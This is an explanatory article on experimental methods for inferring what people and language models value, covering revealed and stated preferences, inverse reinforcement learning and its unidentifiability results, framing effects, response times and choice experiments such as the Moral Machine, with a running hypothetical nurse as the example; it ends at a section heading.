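# Experiments to determine what humans and language models value

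## What it would mean to determine what someone values

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values. It requires a way to find out what people value and, once a system exists, what the system values. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have designed experiments to do both. Some record choices, some use questionnaires or long interviews, and some give people information and time to think before they answer. In recent years researchers have put many of the same choices and questions to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

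These experiments measure different things. For example, a nurse might put family first on a survey but keep taking extra shifts. An observer who has only the hospital's rota sees that she accepted most of the overtime offered last year, and would conclude that she values work, or the money, above evenings at home. If an interviewer went through the figures with her, including what the overtime pays after tax and how many of her children's bedtimes she has missed, and gave her a month to think, she might decide to keep the shifts until she has paid off the mortgage and then stop. She might also have a motive that never comes up, such as a dread of saying no to the ward manager.

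An experiment could measure what this nurse chooses, what she says, what she would endorse on reflection, or the drives that underlie all three, and in her case each measurement gives a different answer.

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) gives a similar list of things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The nurse's overtime record belongs under revealed preferences, and her conclusion after a month's thought belongs under informed preferences. Gabriel uses "interests" to mean what is objectively good for her, and "values" to mean what one morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it. An experimenter can collect people's beliefs about both, but Gabriel argues that studying what people do or believe is not enough to work out what ought to happen, because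 people can be mistaken.

Gabriel's list does not include drives. The closest idea in economics is in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008), which attributes behaviour to a person's true interests combined with other causes, including myopic impulses, inattention and error.

### What counts as a value

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell try to cover several of these targets with one definition. They define human values as, roughly, whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and with allowance for differences between groups. The definition starts from the causes of choice and ends with considered judgement, so what counts as a value depends almost entirely on the correction. For example, dread of the ward manager is a cause of the nurse's choices, but reflection would presumably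 exclude it.

Irving and Askell describe the correction as a thought experiment in which someone points out the nurse's biases in a way that helps her avoid them, and she has all the knowledge in the world and as long as she likes to think. The target is the answer she would give in this state, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are unsure that the idea is well defined for actual people, and they cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone shell. If there is no such agent inside the nurse, her answer might depend on which argument she heard first.

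*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) uses a narrower definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are the criteria people choose by, excluding those that only serve some further end. If the nurse works overtime to pay for her children's schooling, the money is a means and her family is the criterion, so the rota no longer contradicts the survey. Irving and Askell use "values" to mean the full set of a person's detailed preferences and explicitly exclude general goals such as happiness or loyalty, so on their usage "family first" is at best a summary of the nurse's values.

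A workable compromise is to define a value as anything a person or system treats as worth having, doing or protecting across many situations, and a preference as a particular subject's ranking of one option over another. Family could then be a value, and ranking this evening at home above working a shift would be a preference.

Most alignment research does not make this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated values as measurable and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% of the papers took principles as their basis, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

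Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have titles about training systems on human preferences or human feedback, so some of the lean towards preferences comes from how they chose the sample. The papers were also hard to score consistently. Two raters read each paper and agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined value, but when most papers fall into one category, two raters will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.54 on whether a paper treats values as measurable but only 0.22 on whether it defined value, so the 79% figure is rough.

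Other papers support the general picture, though. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from a different database and found that their definitions of value alignment were "diverse and often shallow", and that some gave none. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the same complaint about the field's popular goal of "helpful, honest, and harmless" systems, since helpfulness is about what is useful to someone, harmlessness is about norms, and honesty is somewhere between the two.

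### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is one the subject reports when the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from a choice whose consequences the subject experiences. The nurse's survey answer is a stated preference, and her overtime record is evidence of a revealed one.

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices and dismissed their reports as unreliable, and the two can differ widely. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of them planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

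The employees' savings records don't establish that they really preferred to save less, because enrollment depends heavily on the default. At four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans, 25% to 43% of new employees had enrolled after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and they could opt out. The options were the same under both rules, so if the records revealed preferences, employees would have opposite preferences depending on what happens when they do nothing. The nurse's rota has the same weakness as evidence if her hospital assigns overtime to anyone who doesn't object.

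Active choices can also conflict with each other. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to everything later. If the nurse uses these weights, her choice can depend on when she makes it. Refusing a shift causes her 4 units of discomfort immediately and brings 6 units of family life afterwards. When she plans next month, both lie in the future, so refusing is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1 and she decides to refuse. When the manager rings, the discomfort is immediate, so refusing is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 and she takes the shift. Her behaviour reveals two sets of preferences, and an observer cannot pick between them without assuming which one should count.

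Self-reports at least provide information when there is no choice to observe. Beshears and colleagues therefore give them some weight, but don't take them at face value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the point about choices to software, noting that a person may click on a link even though doing so neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection. They argue that preferences, whether stated or revealed, are a poor stand-in for values however well one measures them. A preference only ranks two options. It leaves out the person's reasons, and without those it is hard to predict how she would choose in a new situation. Suppose the nurse prefers the shift to the evening at home. Whether she would still prefer it at half the pay, or with a different manager, depends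 on whether she is working for the money, for her patients or out of fear, and the ranking is the same in each case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences on the spot from values such as helpfulness or honesty. They propose modelling this in stages, where a person evaluates the options under each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

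This seems right as a criticism of stopping at preferences. It is a weaker objection to using preferences as evidence, since an experimenter can vary the pay and the manager separately and see which change affects the choice.

### From choices to numbers

To use choices as evidence, researchers need a rule that connects them to what the chooser wants and allows for some inconsistency. The usual rule in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, multiplied by a parameter β for how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimisation. For two options A and B with utilities uA and uB, and with β set to 1, the probability of choosing A is exp(uA) divided by exp(uA) + exp(uB). Dividing top and bottom by exp(uA) gives

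P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate utilities from choices. Suppose the nurse chooses 100 times between an overtime shift and an evening at home, and takes the shift 73 times. The difference in utility that best explains this is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. In another 100 choices, between an evening at home and an unpaid committee meeting, she picks home 88 times, which gives a difference of ln(88/12), or about 2.0. Only differences matter in the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. If we set the evening at home to 0, the shift has a utility of about 1 and the meeting about −2.

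These numbers now predict something nobody has observed. The shift is 3 units above the meeting, so she should choose it over the meeting with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), about 95 times in 100. If she picks it only 60 times, a single scale does not describe her. (The fitted numbers are also less exact than they look. With 100 choices behind it, the difference of 1.0 could plausibly be anything from about 0.6 to 1.4.)

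A fitted utility is a number that predicts choices, and readers can easily mistake it for more than that. Doubling every utility while halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a large difference can mean a strong preference or just a very consistent chooser. The model also treats mistakes as random noise, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people err systematically, for instance by reacting to how someone frames the options. And because the model puts everything on one scale, it assigns a difference of zero both to a nurse who chooses each option half the time because she does not care which she gets and to one who does so because she cannot weigh her patients against her children. Adding a small bonus to the shift could distinguish them, since it should lead the indifferent nurse to take the shift but have little effect on the torn one.

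### Testing a claimed measurement

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Smart and colleagues' kappa scores are one measure of reliability, based on how well a second rater's judgments match the first's. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. If the nurse puts family first on a questionnaire every month, the questionnaire is reliable, but it may be capturing her wish to look like a good mother.

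Identification is a separate matter, and no amount of repetition will secure it. A value is identified if the data, together with the assumptions the researcher states, leave only one answer possible. Beshears and colleagues give an example from saving. A household that saves little may care little about the future and forecast its health costs correctly, or it may care a great deal and underestimate those costs. The savings record is the same either way. More years of the same record would not help, though a question about expected health costs might. (There is a formal proof that the trouble is general and that behaviour alone underdetermines values.)

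With these ideas in hand, one can put four tests to any claim to have measured what a subject values:

- The result repeats, including when the experimenter rewords the question or reorders the options.
- It agrees with the results of other methods.
- It predicts new choices that have consequences for the subject.
- The subject endorses it on reflection.

No single test is enough. Default effects can repeat year after year, so a stable choice may not reflect a value. Two methods can agree because they share a flaw, as two surveys will if the nurse wants to impress both interviewers. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the methods have different flaws. Prediction is harder to pass by accident, but a good model of the nurse's dread of her manager would predict her overtime very well without describing anything she cares about. Requiring her endorsement guards against that, but a persuasive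 interviewer can talk her into giving it. Beshears and colleagues warn that some "education" is little more than marketing or brainwashing.

The tests can also disagree with each other. In the American survey data that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year and then started again. We can predict what these people do by assuming that they value smoking, but they reject that description and endorse one that predicts their behaviour badly, that they value being non-smokers. Averaging the two results would be a mistake because they describe different things. If a result predicts behaviour but the person doesn't endorse it, it is probably a drive or a habit. If the person endorses it but it doesn't predict behaviour, it is a considered judgement they don't manage to act on. The difference matters for alignment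 because a system built on the first result would offer the smoker a cigarette. A result that fails to repeat is also ambiguous, because people's values change. If a nurse's answers shift after the birth of a child, they were not necessarily measured badly.

All of this assumes that there is something definite to find, which some researchers doubt.

### The same tests for a language model

An experimenter can also run the four tests on language models. The experimenter can offer a model pairs of options, fit utilities to its choices with the same formula used for people, then reword the pairs and check whether the utilities stay the same. The utilities can also be compared with the model's answers to a questionnaire. If the model can act, by running programs or sending messages, the experimenter can check whether the utilities predict what it does when its choices take effect. Finally, the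 experimenter can show the model the resulting description of its values, with arguments for and against it, and record whether the model accepts it.

These tests do not presuppose that the model is conscious. They measure patterns in what a subject does and says, and would give the same results whether or not the subject has experiences. Economists already study households this way. They estimate from savings records that households discount the future by around 5% a year, without implying that a household has experiences beyond those of its members. Consciousness may well affect whether a model's values matter morally, but not whether they predict its behaviour.

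The tests do change somewhat in the new setting. Repetition is cheap, because an experimenter can put the same question to a fresh copy of the model thousands of times. Endorsement is weaker evidence, since the model's verdict on its own values is one more output of the training that produced those values. (A person's upbringing raises a milder version of the same worry.)

Models can also fail these tests. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) summarises work by Khan and colleagues (2025), who found that surveys of language models' cultural values did not meet the assumptions of stability and extrapolability, which correspond roughly to repetition and prediction. It also reports that Rozen and colleagues (2024) found coherent, human-like value structures in models only when the prompt included a description of a person. With such a prompt, it is unclear whether the experimenter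 has measured the values of the model or those of the character described.

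## Why observing behaviour is not enough

Computer scientists ran into the identification problem when they tried to make machines infer people's goals from their behaviour. They have since proved exact results about how bad the problem is and which experiments reduce it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward, a number for each situation it can end up in, and the system learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, an observer watches what someone does and looks for a reward that would make this behaviour the best available. A typical use is driving, where people have trouble describing what they are trying to achieve at each moment but can demonstrate it. A system that has learned the reward can apply it on roads the driver never took.

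Ng and Russell showed that the rewards consistent with a given behaviour are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires the action the person took to be worth at least as much, in the long run, as one of the actions she could have taken instead. Usually infinitely many rewards satisfy the whole list. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers mostly chose among the solutions with rules of thumb, such as picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

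The method also assumes that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random noise, as in the Boltzmann model. A nurse who takes extra shifts because she dreads saying no to her manager breaks this assumption, and someone using the method would conclude that she likes the shifts.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption and ask what the observer can still learn. They describe a person by her reward, R, and her planner, p, both hidden from the observer. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and limits. Its output is her policy, π, a list of what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows it perfectly from the start, so watching her for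 longer would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose the nurse eats a slice of cake in the staff room whenever it is free, and declines when it costs £10. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of a slice | Value of £1 | How she chooses | Free slice | Slice for £10 |
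|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent cake-lover | 3 | 1 | Takes the best option | Eats (3 against 0) | Declines (−7 against 0) |
| Perverse cake-hater | −3 | −1 | Takes the worst option | Eats (−3 against 0) | Declines (7 against 0) |
| Indifferent, acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list | Eats | Declines |

Trying more prices would not help. The cake-lover and the cake-hater would make the same choices at £2 or £5, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing leaves every decision unchanged. The nurse who acts by rote would just have a longer list of actions to follow. Asking the nurse whether she likes cake doesn't help either, because her answer is one more action in her policy. The cake-hater would also say "I like cake", because she would choose the worst thing to say.

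The explanations matter to anyone trying to help her. Suppose an assistant must decide whether to stock the staff room with cake, and each outcome is worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to her. If it brings cake and she rates cake at −1 and no cake at 1, she ends up 2 units worse off than she could have been. This shortfall is the assistant's regret, and 2 is the maximum. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average whether she loves cake or hates it, so its regret is at most 1, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), who proved that for any policy π an assistant follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the maximum:

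max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R)

Since the nurse's behaviour rules out no reward at all, observing her does nothing to lower this floor.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations, does not solve this problem, even though it gets researchers out of many similar impossibility results and the perverse cake-hater looks like the kind of needlessly complicated theory scientists reject. It fails here for two reasons.

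Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any planner and reward that fit the nurse's policy are enough to reconstruct it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The rote explanation is close to this minimum because it is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. An odd version of the cake-lover, in which her only desire is to do exactly what she does in each situation, is also close to the minimum.

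A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to record where they go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those buyers has to include figures for this bias as well as what they paid. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they label this a conjecture.

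The second reason doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning the competent cake-lover into the perverse cake-hater takes two minus signs, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Even an observer who had found the right explanation could not use simplicity to choose it over its opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in some languages the sensible explanation is the shortest. But an observer would already have to know the right answer to pick such a language. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. The first change leaves the rote explanation as simple as before. The second excludes it, but allows mixtures that use one degenerate explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest.

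### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives us no reason to believe that the nurse is a perverse cake-hater, but it shows that our grounds for dismissing the idea don't come from her behaviour. They come from our assumption that people are roughly competent at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they determine what counts as a mistake. The rival explanations that cause trouble in practice are less absurd, such as liking overtime and dreading the manager's reaction. Both are ordinary motives, and choosing between them requires the same kind of assumption.

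People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. They don't share all of them, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some people in the second study switched sides after hearing an argument. An experimenter therefore has to choose the assumptions and state them. Some researchers write down particular biases, such as a tendency to overweight the present, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. Armstrong later proposed assembling a person's values from her own partial preferences.

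The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence about how someone reaches a decision could still help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half. Either finding would show which outcome she wants, provided we were right to label the estimated quantity "chance of winning". Without access to the procedure, experimenters have to vary the situation and add assumptions that are weaker than full rationality, or at least easier to check.

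### Changing the environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why the same behaviour fits many rewards. The first, representational unidentifiability, is that some rewards are only different ways of writing the same thing. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices in cents lead to the same purchases as prices in dollars. This kind is harmless. The paper also includes the zero reward in this category, since no experiment can exclude it. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards really differ but produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer watched, and observing behaviour in new environments can remove it.

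In Amin and Singh's example, an animal in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when y is on the way. An experimenter can tell which is true by moving the walls. In a further maze, the animal goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If rewards lose 20% of their value with each step of delay, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) as much as x. This calculation depends on the discount rate, which Amin and Singh treat as known. An animal with a steeper discount rate would make the same choice even if it liked y less.

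An experimenter who could rearrange the environment freely would need few trials to learn what a subject values. Amin and Singh first have the subject choose between many pairs of situations at once, which halves the candidates for the best situation in each trial. They find the worst in the same way. They then have the subject choose between each remaining situation and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the subject is indifferent. With 100 situations, about seven trials find the best, seven more find the worst, and another seven estimate every other value to within 1% of the range. Results from a single environment are poor. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, the best method that used one environment misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

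*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work had used one fixed environment. This made the problem look more hopeless than it is. But the guarantee holds only if the subject acts optimally in every environment. For the perverse cake-hater, the procedure would return the exact opposite of her values.

Checking whether a machine's values match a person's is easier than recovering the machine's values in full. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this check to a driving test, and proves that watching a robot in two environments that the tester designs is enough to verify its alignment across an infinite family of others. This result, too, requires a robot that acts rationally on some reward, so it doesn't cover one that plans badly.

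### Changing a frame that should not matter

Economists call a feature of the situation a "frame" if it affects what people choose but not which option is better for them. One example is which retirement plan is the default. By varying the frame, an experimenter can detect some mistaken choices without assuming that people are rational.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the most cautious way to use such variation. Roughly, it ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the nurse works a shift when the rota assigns it to her but skips it when she would have to sign up, this rule leaves the two options unranked. The rule never overrules a choice, and it avoids unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives, as *Behavioral Welfare Economics* notes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't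 try to infer a hidden reward. But the rule can't rank the options for people whose choice between them depends on the frame. It is also hard to apply to most real data, which show each person's choices under only one frame.

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) adds assumptions to infer more from people's choices. Suppose an experimenter randomly gives people a form with either option A or option B already ticked, and 80% choose A when A is the default, compared with 40% when B is the default.

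If ticking an option by default never puts anyone off it, the 40% who pick A when B is ticked would also pick A when A is ticked. Likewise, the 20% who pick B when A is ticked would pick B either way. The remaining 40% choose whichever option is ticked. Two-thirds of the 60% who choose consistently choose A, but we don't yet know what the default-followers prefer. The share of the population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40%, if all the default-followers prefer B, to 80%, if they all prefer A.

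Without the assumption that defaults only attract people, up to 20% of people could be contrarians who choose whichever option is not ticked. If 20% are contrarians, another 20% choose A consistently, nobody chooses B consistently and 60% follow the default, which gives the same 80% and 40%. The share preferring A could then be anything from 20% to 100%, a much wider range than before.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Enrolment was 49% before the change and 86% after it. If a default never pushes people towards the other option, 63% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default. Of these, 78% preferred to enrol, and the share for all employees lies between 49% and 86%. Narrowing this range requires a guess about what the default-followers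 prefer. If they have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, 75% of all employees prefer to enrol. If people instead follow the default because they have little at stake, the estimate is 69%. Both estimates use the same records and differ only because of the assumption about default-followers. It looks fairly safe to conclude that most employees prefer to enrol, but the size of the majority is less certain.

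Instead of guessing, an experimenter who can run new trials can make people less sensitive to the default without affecting what they prefer. Goldin and Reck suggest giving people more time or a simpler form, for example. Say that with a simpler form, 70% choose A when A is the default and 50% when B is. Now 50% choose A consistently and 30% choose B consistently, so 20% of the population has stopped following the default. Half of these people prefer A. The possible share of the whole population that prefers A narrows to between 50% and 70%.

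The method assumes that people who choose the same option under every frame prefer that option, and Goldin and Reck are clear about where this assumption fails. Varying a frame reveals only the mistakes that the frame causes. An employee who is too impatient to save may decline to enrol under either default, and the method would record that she prefers not to save. Similarly, if the nurse works the shift under both rotas because she dreads her manager, the method would record that she wants to work it.

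### Recording response times

The Boltzmann formula, which turned the nurse's 73 shifts in 100 choices into a difference in utility, assumes a particular pattern of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) restates a result, already known to specialists, that choice frequencies don't reveal even which option a person prefers unless we assume something about the noise.

Their example is a choice between £1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of £20 (the currency makes no difference). The person's appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next, and she takes the certain £1 60% of the time. But when she prefers the £1, she prefers it by at most 0.83 units of utility, whereas when she prefers the gamble the difference can reach 2.31. Averaged over all occasions, the gamble comes out ahead by about 0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude the opposite.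 (One might doubt whether her average utility is the right thing to call her preference, but this is what such models set out to estimate.)

Response times help because people generally decide faster when the options are further apart in value. Psychologists have found this pattern in judgements about which of two numbers is larger and in choices between colours, and economists have found it in choices about risk and delay. A quick choice therefore suggests a large difference in utility on that occasion.

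Let p be the share of occasions on which the person chooses x over y, and let F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) be the shares of her x-choices and y-choices that take no longer than time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

F(y)(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F(x)(t) for every t

If we multiply both sides by 1 − p, the condition becomes that, within any time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y. Suppose that within two seconds the nurse has picked the shift 30 times and home 10 times, and that the shift stays ahead at every other limit up to the final count of 73 to 27. Then we can conclude that she prefers the shift without using the Boltzmann formula. If her twelve fastest decisions were all for home, the condition would fail and we couldn't conclude this, because she might have wanted to be at home very badly on a few occasions.

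The condition can hold only for an option that the person chooses at least half the time, so it either confirms the majority choice or is inconclusive. In the gambling example, the fastest choices are all for the gamble, so the condition is inconclusive, which is enough to prevent the analyst's mistake. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can also use response times to predict choices nobody has observed. If the nurse picks home over a committee meeting quickly but home over the shift slowly, then her preference for home is stronger over the meeting than over the shift, and she should prefer the shift to the meeting. Measuring this correctly requires comparing a different percentile of the response times for each pair, depending on how often she chose home. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the approach to surveys, where response times can help to identify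 a group's preferences and to measure biases in how people answer.

The assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger is among the easier ones to test of those experimenters add to choice data, because it can be checked in tasks where the right answer is known, and it holds there. It is less reliable when habit or impulse influences the decision, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge. If the nurse says yes as soon as her manager rings because she dreads an argument, her speed will make it look as though she badly wants the shift.

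## Choice experiments with people

Changing a default or timing a decision helps an observer interpret a choice between existing options. In a choice experiment, the researcher designs the options so that they differ in exactly the respects she wants to compare. The choice may be hypothetical, or the subject may have to pay for what she picks or believe that her choice will cause an animal to get an electric shock.

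### Putting a price on a missed bedtime

A researcher who wants to know how much a nurse minds missing her children's bedtime can't learn much from the shifts she works, because late shifts may also pay more. In a discrete-choice experiment, also known as a conjoint experiment, the researcher invents pairs of shifts, describes each by a few attributes such as pay, finishing time and manager, and asks the nurse to pick one from each pair. The attributes vary independently, so late shifts pay no more on average than early ones, and the researcher can estimate the effect of each attribute separately.

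The estimate uses the Boltzmann formula again, but treats the utility of a shift as a sum over its attributes. Say that when two shifts differ only in that one pays £50 more, she takes the better-paid shift 73 times in 100. As before, this gives a difference in utility of about 1.0, which is 0.02 per pound. When two shifts differ only in that one runs past bedtime, she takes the late one 23 times in 100, which gives ln(23/77), or about −1.2. So

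utility of a shift = 0.02 × pay in pounds − 1.2 if she misses bedtime

Dividing 1.2 by 0.02 gives a trade-off rate of £60 per bedtime. If the late shift pays £60 more, she should take it half the time. If it pays only £30 more, its utility is 0.6 lower than that of the early shift, and she should take it about 35 times in 100. (In practice researchers vary all the attributes at once and estimate the coefficients together, which takes fewer questions.)

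Unlike a single fitted utility, the trade-off rate doesn't depend on how consistently the nurse chooses. If she became twice as consistent, both coefficients would double and their ratio would still be £60.

The rate depends on strong assumptions, though. In the formula, every pound counts the same and enough money can compensate for anything. The researcher also chooses the attributes, so if the nurse cares most about her patients and no attribute mentions them, the coefficients will not show it. Her answers are stated preferences, since she never works any of these shifts.

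### The Moral Machine

A conjoint experiment can ask about choices that nobody could stage, because the options are imaginary. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. Each group had one to five characters. The dilemmas varied nine attributes, including the characters' age, sex and number, whether they were crossing the road legally, and whether the car would have to swerve to save them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, almost all drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

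Awad and colleagues report the effect of each attribute as a difference in probabilities. For age, they subtract the probability of sparing old characters from the probability of sparing young ones, averaging over everything else in the scene, and get 0.49. Since one group lives and the other dies, visitors saved the young about three times in four (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). The other strong preferences were for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

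An average like this gives little information about how opinion is distributed. An effect of 0.49 would arise if every visitor saved the young three-quarters of the time, or if three-quarters of visitors always saved the young and everyone else always saved the old. The site also had no button for people who think a car should ignore age. When two groups differed only in age, these visitors had to choose one anyway, and their choice was counted as a preference however they made it.

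The visitors also chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. As some reassurance, Awad and colleagues report that visitors' choices differed more from American ones in countries that were less culturally similar to the United States according to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. The correlation was 0.49. The experiment and the questionnaire therefore partly agree, although participants had nothing at stake in either.

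Even a perfect survey of people's preferences would not settle what cars should do. In 2017 a German government commission ruled out any distinction between victims by age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who side with the commission will have to explain themselves when a car kills a child to save an adult, but they don't claim that the public's preference should prevail.

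### Paying for the answer

The simplest way to give a choice consequences is to sell the subject something. If she buys a mug for £3, the researcher learns only that it is worth at least £3 to her. Asking for the most she would pay gives a more exact answer, but if she expects to be charged that amount, she has a reason to understate it.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, removes this reason. The nurse states her bid, and then the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at that price. If it is higher, she keeps her money. Her bid determines which prices she accepts but not the price she pays, so she does best to bid what the mug is worth to her and accept every price up to that amount.

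Suppose the mug is worth £6 to her and the price is equally likely to be any whole number of pounds from 1 to 10:

| Bid | If the price is £5 | If the price is £7 | Average gain over all ten prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | Misses a gain of £1 | Doesn't buy | £1.40 |
| £6 | Buys and gains £1 | Doesn't buy | £1.50 |
| £8 | Buys and gains £1 | Buys and loses £1 | £1.20 |

Whatever the price, no bid leaves the nurse better off than £6, so the procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning that the subject's best strategy is to bid truthfully. But the incentive is weak, because carelessly bidding £4 instead of £6 costs the nurse only 10p on average. Some people bid wrongly even for items with a known cash value.

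The procedure also works outside the laboratory. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2019), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay*, used it to sell clean-water technology in northern Ghana, and found that people would pay little compared with its cost. A bid depends on how much money someone has as well as on what they want, so a poor household may bid low for clean water even if it considers clean water vital. A researcher would need to adjust for wealth to compare people's values using their bids, and the right adjustment is debatable.

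### How much people overstate

When nothing is at stake, people usually say they would pay more than they actually do. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and several teams have pooled the studies that measure it:

- List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, found that subjects in 29 studies overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average.
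- Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons from 50 papers. The plain average of the ratios was 3.2, but they ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, and the pooled estimate from the meta-analysis was only 1.79.
- Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies of ordinary products and found an average gap of 21%.

These figures differ too much to support a general correction factor. Part of the disagreement comes from averaging, since a few extreme ratios can greatly raise the mean. The rest probably comes from differences in the products studied. People buy consumer goods regularly and have some idea of what they would pay for them. Even among these goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found a bigger gap for expensive and specialist products.

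Overstatement does more harm to a study of values when it is uneven. If the nurse tripled every amount, her answers would still rank the goods correctly. But if she says she would give £30 to protect a river and pay £20 for a scarf, when she would really give £10 and pay £15, her answers put the two in the wrong order. List and Gallet found that the gap between stated and actual payments differs in size between public goods, such as a clean river, and private ones.

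Researchers have tried to reduce the gap by warning people about it, by telling them that their answers may affect a real decision, or by asking afterwards how sure they are. Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and concluded that these techniques help. They also concluded that using choice experiments helps, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods such as choice experiments overstate real payments by more than asking people directly what they would pay. So it isn't safe to assume that hypothetical choices are more accurate than direct answers about price.

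### A real dilemma with mice

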